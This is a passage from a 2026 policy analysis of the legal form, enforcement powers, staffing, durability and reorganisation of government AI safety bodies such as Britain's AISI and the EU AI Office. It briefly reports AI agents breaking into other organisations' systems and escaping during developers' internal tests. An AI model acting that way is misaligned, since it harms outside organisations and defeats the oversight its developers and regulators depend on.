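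The rules for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes the powers that took effect then. The office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model and obtain access where necessary under Article 92, and require corrective measures under Article 93. Article 101 provides for fines, which Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put at up to 3% of a company's global turnover. The Commission can also interview a company's staff and bar its products from the EU market, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

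AISI can only ask, while the AI Office can start with a letter and end with a fine.

The AI Office began by sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office assumed that developers had used the year's grace period to prepare their documents, and it asked those whose models pose systemic risks additional questions.

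A harder case arose when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. By mid-October the office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned the two companies and that campaigners were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Neither company had been fined, so the office's strongest power was still untested.

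The EU has gained access to models more slowly than the law might suggest. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, before the powers took effect. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access had come after a long delay. The Commission had gained the right to require access a few weeks earlier, which may or may not have been the reason. AISI, which has no legal powers, had examined Mythos 5 before its release. A legal right is probably most useful when a company refuses access outright, and less useful for getting a model early.

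Access may not be enough either. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. An inspector could read every document and still not see that a company had made these choices, let alone why. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without telling companies which to make. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. That might expose more of the reasoning, but it would raise the same worry about independence as Burnham's suggestion of embedded experts in Britain.

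### Hiring under EU staff rules

The AI Office has struggled to find people to use its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a parliamentary reply that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. A few days later McNeil reported that another 38 people would join the office to monitor companies. Even the higher figure for the safety unit is less than half of AISI's technical staff.

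The Commission employs permanent officials and two kinds of temporary staff. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work. Contract agents add capacity where there are too few officials (European Commission vacancy notice, 2025). The AI Office has recruited specialists as both temporary agents and contract agents. Its latest call was for about 40 contract agents during 2027, if the budget allows (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

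A machine-learning researcher who answered that call would get a one-year contract, which the Commission could extend to a maximum of six years. She would have to be an EU citizen with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. She would register in the EU's recruitment database and separately tell the AI Office that she was interested. If a suitable post came up, she might have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and passing the test would not guarantee her a job.

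An American engineer could perhaps join AISI under an exception to its nationality rules, but could not apply to the AI Office. Most British researchers could not apply there either, although London has one of Europe's largest groups of AI specialists.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, described the results. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000 (roughly £41,000 to £89,000), while AISI's technical scale then went up to £145,000. EU staff pay low taxes, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it at senior levels. At least two people had moved from the AI Office to AISI that year, though the safety unit had also recruited someone from AISI. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty nine months after applications closed,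 but the Commission has since filled it.

Transformer also reported that pressure to balance the nationalities of staff had slowed hiring. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this and thought an unspoken political wish was more likely. The Commission's notice supports his view. It lists member states including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but says that recruitment is strictly on merit and that no posts are reserved for any nationality. An informal preference could still slow decisions, and a rejected candidate would struggle to prove it.

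These problems come from the EU's staff rules rather than from the office's place inside an executive body. Britain's AISI is also inside one, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could act like one of the "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The Commission put its office under a strong law but mostly left the employment rules alone, while Britain loosened those rules for AISI without giving it a comparable law.

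### What the 2024 study argued, and what has changed

Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". All three were technical government bodies that worked mainly on the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate companies. The researchers argued that being part of government helped the institutes gain access and information, and that state backing gave them legitimacy when they brought governments together or tried to build a scientific consensus. They also raised doubts, including that the institutes' close and productive ties to industry might affect their impartiality.

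The argument about access was reasonable in 2024, when the institutes were new and companies wanted good relations with governments that might regulate them. Later events suggest that it matters a great deal which government an institute belongs to. The American center was able to sign new testing agreements in 2026 despite having very little money and no permanent director for most of the year. AISI was larger and better funded, but lost early access for a time when the White House intervened. State backing helped the tester in the developers' home country, but did little for a foreign one until its government had negotiated with Washington.

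Governments have also become more willing to use their control over the institutes they own. The American center's public silence on leading models shows a drawback of governmental status, which the study treated mostly as a source of authority. A government that can get its testers access to a company can also stop them from disclosing what they found.

The first wave's common identity has weakened too, as the British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. The study suggested that a second wave might put more weight on innovation, which could appeal to developing countries such as India. India created an institute in 2025, but the most prominent shift towards innovation came from the US, a founding member of the first wave. The EU AI Office, which the study set apart because of its broader mandate, now differs even more from the others because it can enforce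 the law.

### How far the comparison goes

Nine institutes, counting AISI, are too few to isolate the effect of legal form. Only three have hosts clearly outside a ministry, and there is little public information about those three. The Japanese and Korean institutes have had no reporting like that on CAISSI's directors or the AI Office's vacancies. Research hosts may have been calmer places to work, or journalists may only have paid them less attention.

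The institutes differ in more than legal form. The developers that matter most to them are American, which gives the US center an advantage that neither a Japanese agency nor a Singaporean university could gain by changing its legal status. The EU has a market large enough to support its legal demands. Britain has spent unusually heavily. If AISI gets better access than Singapore's institute, the reason may be its place in a ministry, but it may also be its budget, its head start or its links with intelligence agencies.

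The categories are also rougher than they look in the table, and counting NIST as "inside" and Japan's agency as "outside" may exaggerate the difference between them. NIST is part of a department, but it has its own director and a long-standing scientific reputation, which makes it more like the Met Office than a British directorate. Japan's agency is outside the ministries, but its AI institute takes direction from the centre of government.

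Comparisons between institutes of the same legal form are more informative. AISI and CAISSI are both units of a government department, but one publishes comparisons of named companies' models and the other has reportedly had to stop. AISI and the AI Office both employ public officials, but only AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Legal form cannot explain either difference. Better explanations are how a government uses its control and which exceptions it will make to its employment rules.

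The American center in 2026 is the nearest thing to an experiment. Its legal form, its budget and the companies around it stayed roughly the same while the White House became more closely involved, and the reported order to stop publishing came about two months after Lutnick invited the two officials. That sequence fits the fear that political control silences testers. But the models were also becoming much better at cyber attacks during those months, and an administration worried about national security might have restricted the reports no matter who managed the center.

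## Whether separate bodies perform better and last longer

Since the 1980s, many governments have moved work out of ministries because they believed specialists with their own managers would do it better. Researchers, who call this agencification, have compared its results across countries and tracked how many of the new bodies survived. Most of the bodies they studied deliver services, regulate markets or advise ministers, and few resemble a research laboratory like AISI.

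### Performance after leaving the ministry

Overman and van Thiel (2015) made the broadest comparison, covering 20 countries, in *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*. They found that in countries that delivered more public services through semi-autonomous agencies, the public sector as a whole had lower output and efficiency.

According to the Dutch article *Lessen uit verzelfstandiging* (Overman, 2017), the comparison used international rankings of public sectors, such as those of the OECD and the World Bank. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how much each government spent, how heavy its regulation seemed, and how far it relied on markets to deliver services. Comparing whole countries also picks up a problem that a study of single agencies would miss, because every agency can improve its own work while coordination between them gets worse.

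The comparison cannot show that agencies caused the poor results. *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies* (Meijer, 2016), a review of Overman's doctoral thesis, pointed out that the data came from a single point in time. Some post-communist governments may have created agencies because their ministries were already performing badly, which would produce the same pattern. Meijer also noted that agencies were associated with better performance in seven of the eight sectors where they appeared before 1980. He suspected that agencies suit services that resemble a market. Testing AI models for the government bears little resemblance to a market, since AISI has no paying customers and the disasters it helps to avoid are hard to count.

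Overman and van Thiel measured value for money by dividing a country's performance score by the share of national income its government spent. Cingolani and Fazekas (2019), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, instead matched individual contracts that agencies in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom awarded between 2006 and 2016 with similar contracts from the rest of central government. The agencies paid 9.4% less than the reference price on average, while the other organisations paid 6.6% less. Agencies that were at least six years old saved considerably more than younger ones.

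However, all of that average gain came from Spain, where agencies did better by 7.3 percentage points. German agencies did slightly worse than the rest of government. British agencies did better by 0.3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They attracted about two more bidders per contract but took 48 days longer to choose a winner.

Earlier research was also inconsistent. Cingolani and Fazekas describe a study by Vining, Laurin and Weimer in which 13 agencies in Québec became more efficient, though the gains shrank over time. They also describe a study of 44 South Korean agencies by Kim and Cho, in which more freedom over staff and money was associated with worse performance.

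Overman had better data on how staff reacted, because he followed employees of three organisations over time and compared those in agencies with those in ministries. According to Meijer, the agency staff became less satisfied, mainly because of their career prospects and the emphasis on results. AISI's policy and operations staff might have the same complaint about career prospects if they lost access to civil service jobs elsewhere. That loss would probably matter less to its researchers, who tend to build their careers outside government.

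*Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?* (Overman, 2017) compared attitudes to tax and police services in 15 countries and found no sign that people were more satisfied with services run by agencies. Where an agency collected taxes, dissatisfied taxpayers blamed the agency and were less critical of the government. A minister might like a separate AI institute because it could also draw blame away from the government.

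These studies measured prices, rankings and satisfaction, not the quality of scientific work. They give good reason to doubt that AISI would do better simply by leaving its department, but they don't show that it would do worse. Overman himself advised against taking agencies back into ministries. The Dutch government considered doing this with ProRail, which runs the country's railway tracks, but chose a smaller change because the cost was so high. Overman also argued that specialists keep much of their independence wherever they work, because their superiors know less than they do. AISI's experience as a directorate fits that argument well.

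### How long public bodies last

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period, contrary to political scientists' earlier view that government agencies almost never closed. The paper also estimated what raised or lowered an agency's risk of closing in any year, given that it had survived until then.

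Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to close as those the executive created alone. The risk of closure rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both Congress and the White House when it created the agency and the other party then won control of both.

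Lewis left research institutions out of his figures, but one of his historical examples, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, is close to AISI's situation. The bureau was a research unit inside the US Department of Agriculture. Its forecasts of cotton prices angered members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives. When Dwight Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its work to two other parts of the department.

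Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, examined 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008 and recorded 420 closures. The median age at closure was ten years. They were surprised to find that a body was no more likely to close under a government whose politics differed from those of its founders, even though a prime minister with a majority controls both the executive and the House of Commons. They suggested that ministers may avoid closing bodies for fear that their opponents will retaliate later, or that public bodies adapt enough to satisfy each new government.

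A body's purpose and legal form made more difference. The annual risk for regulators was half that for bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups. For bodies that supplied expertise, as AISI does, it was about a quarter lower, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. Executive non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments had a little over half the risk of advisory committees. We can't infer from that comparison whether AISI would last longer outside its department, because Greasley and Hanretty did not include directorates or executive agencies.

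James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) reached a gloomier conclusion about the executive agencies in *The Politics of Agency Death*. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Meeting its targets did not protect an agency, but agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

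The two British studies are compatible, because a new minister from the same party may still want to make visible changes. Together they suggest that making AISI an executive agency would be a poor way to help it last. AISI gets a great deal of press attention and depends on public money, and both would make it less likely to survive.

### Who can close an institute

| Legal form | Who can close it | What they need to do |
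|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Ministers | Decide to |
| Executive agency | Ministers | Decide to, unless the agency was created by an Act |
| Non-ministerial department | Parliament, if the department is statutory | Pass an Act |
| Non-departmental public body with its own Act | Parliament | Pass an Act, or approve regulations if the law allows them |
| Government-owned company | Ministers, as its owners | Wind it up under company law |
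| Independent charity | Its trustees | Wind it up under charity law |
| University host | The university | Close the institute, subject to its contract with the government |

A statute is the strongest formal protection in the table. Lewis thought it worked partly because abolition needs a vote, and partly because a statutory agency can win allies on the committees that oversee and fund it. In Britain, a determined government can usually get the vote. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish a long list of statutory bodies by order, with Parliament's approval but without separate Acts. Ministers must still explain themselves in public and use parliamentary time to abolish a statutory body, which may be enough to save one they merely find inconvenient.

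Creating a body by law does not guarantee its funding. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding the office and it closed, although the law that created it remained in force.

A budget set for several years is harder to cut, because cutting it means breaking a public promise. AISI's 2023 funding promise survived a change of government the next year, though ministers can still withdraw it. A separate entry in the federal budget made no clear difference to whether the agencies Lewis studied survived, so visibility alone may not help much. Income from other sources seems to give better protection, but AISI's obvious customers are the companies it tests.

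A board can object publicly when ministers threaten the body. It is hard to say how much this helps, because the British bodies with boards lasted longer than advisory committees but were also larger and more expensive to close.

Outside supporters can matter as much as any of these. The Food Standards Agency, a non-ministerial department, was created in response to a series of food scares in the 1990s, when one ministry both promoted farming and policed food safety. The agency soon showed its independence by declining to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. After the 2010 election, the press reported that the new government was considering abolishing it. Greasley and Hanretty attribute its survival to the government's need for credible food regulation, which the large food retailers also wanted. But the agency lost responsibility for food labelling and for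 checking that food was what it was sold as. When horse meat later turned up in beef ready meals, the National Audit Office and the chair of a select committee linked the scandal to those changes.

AISI might fare similarly. Its support among MPs and AI companies would make it politically difficult to close, but taking away one of its research subjects would attract much less attention.

### The break-up of DSIT

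In July 2026 AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, keeping its staff and its work. Andy Burnham had announced within days of becoming prime minister that he would abolish DSIT, which Rishi Sunak had created a little over three years earlier. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Science and innovation went to the business department, and digital government, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department.

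The division of work on AI was messier than that. The culture department took over the Government Digital Service, including the government's own team for building AI tools, while the business department became responsible for AI adoption in the wider economy. Ball wrote that a new Number 10 unit would be in charge of AISI, whereas the official fact sheet assigned it to the Cabinet Office. The two overlap, because a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet contains both Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, but outsiders could not easily tell who would supervise the institute day to day.

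Writing for the Institute for Government, Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had just got through the difficulties of being set up, and that Burnham should have given it more backing instead of abolishing it. Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, reported that critics expected legislation to stall, while supporters hoped for a better coordinated approach in time. *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, in Times Higher Education, sympathised with the critics and noted that Whitehall mergers take years to settle. An earlier department for innovation and universities lasted only from 2007 to 2009.

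There is some evidence of disruption in the first weeks. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reports that, two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee was still asking three secretaries of state what the change meant in practice.

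Reorganisations can cause longer delays. In July 2024 the government moved the Government Digital Service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the science committee's finding that the resulting delays, along with changing priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans. The committee would have preferred the service to stay in the Cabinet Office, but thought it unrealistic to move it back. Two years after its first move, the service moved again, to a different department.

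The visible damage to AISI itself was small and consisted mainly of a late reply to a select committee and an out-of-date web page. Nobody has published figures on delayed evaluations or lost staff, so the full extent of the damage is unknown.

### What reorganisation costs

The Institute for Government's *Costs of creating a new government department revealed* puts the direct cost of setting up a department at £15 million or more, excluding lost productivity. According to Dunton, the think tank estimated that loss by assuming that a fifth of staff would be 20% less productive for ten months. Published accounts disagree about the total. Johnstone's *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (2019) gives it as £34 million, which implies £19 million in lost productivity, while Dunton adds the £34 million to the £15 million.

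Higher pay can cost far more than either. The Institute for Government estimates that creating the Department for Work and Pensions cost around £170 million, mainly because staff received a more generous pay settlement, but it considers this an outlier.

Under the think tank's assumptions, a department loses about 3% of a year's work when it is reorganised. For AISI, with around 200 staff, that would be like losing seven people for a year. This is a rough estimate for whole departments, and a small technical team that carries on with the same experiments might lose less. A separate body with its own payroll and computer systems would probably have lost even less.

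But turning AISI into a separate body would also be a reorganisation. The Guardian's *Labour's new public bodies are likely to come at a high cost* (2024) quotes the Institute for Government's warning that a new public body brings "high fixed costs in terms of time, budget and leadership focus". Public bodies are usually much smaller than departments, so the cost for AISI would probably be less than £15 million. Even half that amount would be more than a tenth of its annual budget.

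### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

One way to avoid the delay is to start inside a department and legislate later. The government tried this with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body on the use of data and AI that it announced in the November 2017 Budget. The centre began work in the culture department, with its own chair and a board of outside experts. Ministers said they would later give it a statutory footing to secure its independence.

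They never did. The centre moved to DSIT in 2023, and that September the government let its advisory board lapse. By February 2024, when the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the centre was an ordinary directorate. Within about six years, a body meant to advise the government independently had become a team that helped carry out government policy. Ministers did not need Parliament's consent for any of these steps.

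AISI has followed the first part of this path, including a promised statute that the government has not delivered. It has much more money, a laboratory and an international reputation, so it would be harder to absorb quietly. But each year it works well without a statute gives ministers another reason to postpone one.

### A rating of "strained"

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) judged AISI's durability directly. In April 2026, Rost rated six ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six qualities. One was institutional resilience, which he defined as the ability to degrade gracefully under stress instead of failing all at once.

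Rost rated AISI's resilience as strained because it had no statute, its name and scope had changed, and nothing was in place to replace it if it lost political support. Its Inspect software was a partial safeguard, since anyone could keep using the published code, but someone would still have to act on the test results.

The ratings are the judgement of one person, Rost, who also devised the framework. He gave the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI the same resilience rating as AISI, although it has decades of legislation behind it. His reasons for the FDA rating included staff cuts of about 15% and weak monitoring of devices after approval. A statute would therefore remove one of his objections to AISI but might not improve its rating.

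The events of July 2026 support Rost's concern about political decisions, since ministers moved AISI again within three months. The extra money in the October Budget is evidence against it. AISI looks well supported for now, but that support comes from the present government and might not continue under a new prime minister.

### When the technology outruns the law

A law that protects an institute can also limit it to the problems Parliament had in mind at the time. An Act for AISI passed in 2023 might well have focused on testing models before release. By 2026, some of the most serious incidents involved AI agents that escaped during a developer's internal tests, when no release was imminent. A narrowly written Act could have left AISI unsure whether it was allowed to work on these incidents.

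Numbers in a law can go out of date even faster. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, like the one in ControlAI's proposal, becomes less useful as developers learn to build capable models with less. A law can also fall behind its own timetable. Rost notes that the technical standards the EU's AI Act relies on have been delayed repeatedly, and that the EU has deferred key obligations.

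The British government set up the Apple and Pear Research Council in 1989 to fund research for fruit growers, who paid for it through a levy. The industry shrank, a review in 2002 criticised the council's performance, and the government dissolved it the next year. Its work went to the Horticultural Development Council, a similar body with a broader remit, which survived by having that remit extended to apples and pears.

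A broad remit is also risky, because it gives ministers more room to decide what the institute works on. Parliament could deal with this by using the Act to fix the institute's purpose and its right to publish, and leaving the list of research subjects to regulations. Similarly, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical AI device together with a defined range of later changes, so the maker does not need new permission for each one.

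The Act could also make it easier to add a subject than to remove one. Under such a rule, Peter Kyle could still have given AISI its criminal misuse team in February 2025 by a simple decision. If bias had been on the list, he would have needed a vote in Parliament to remove it.
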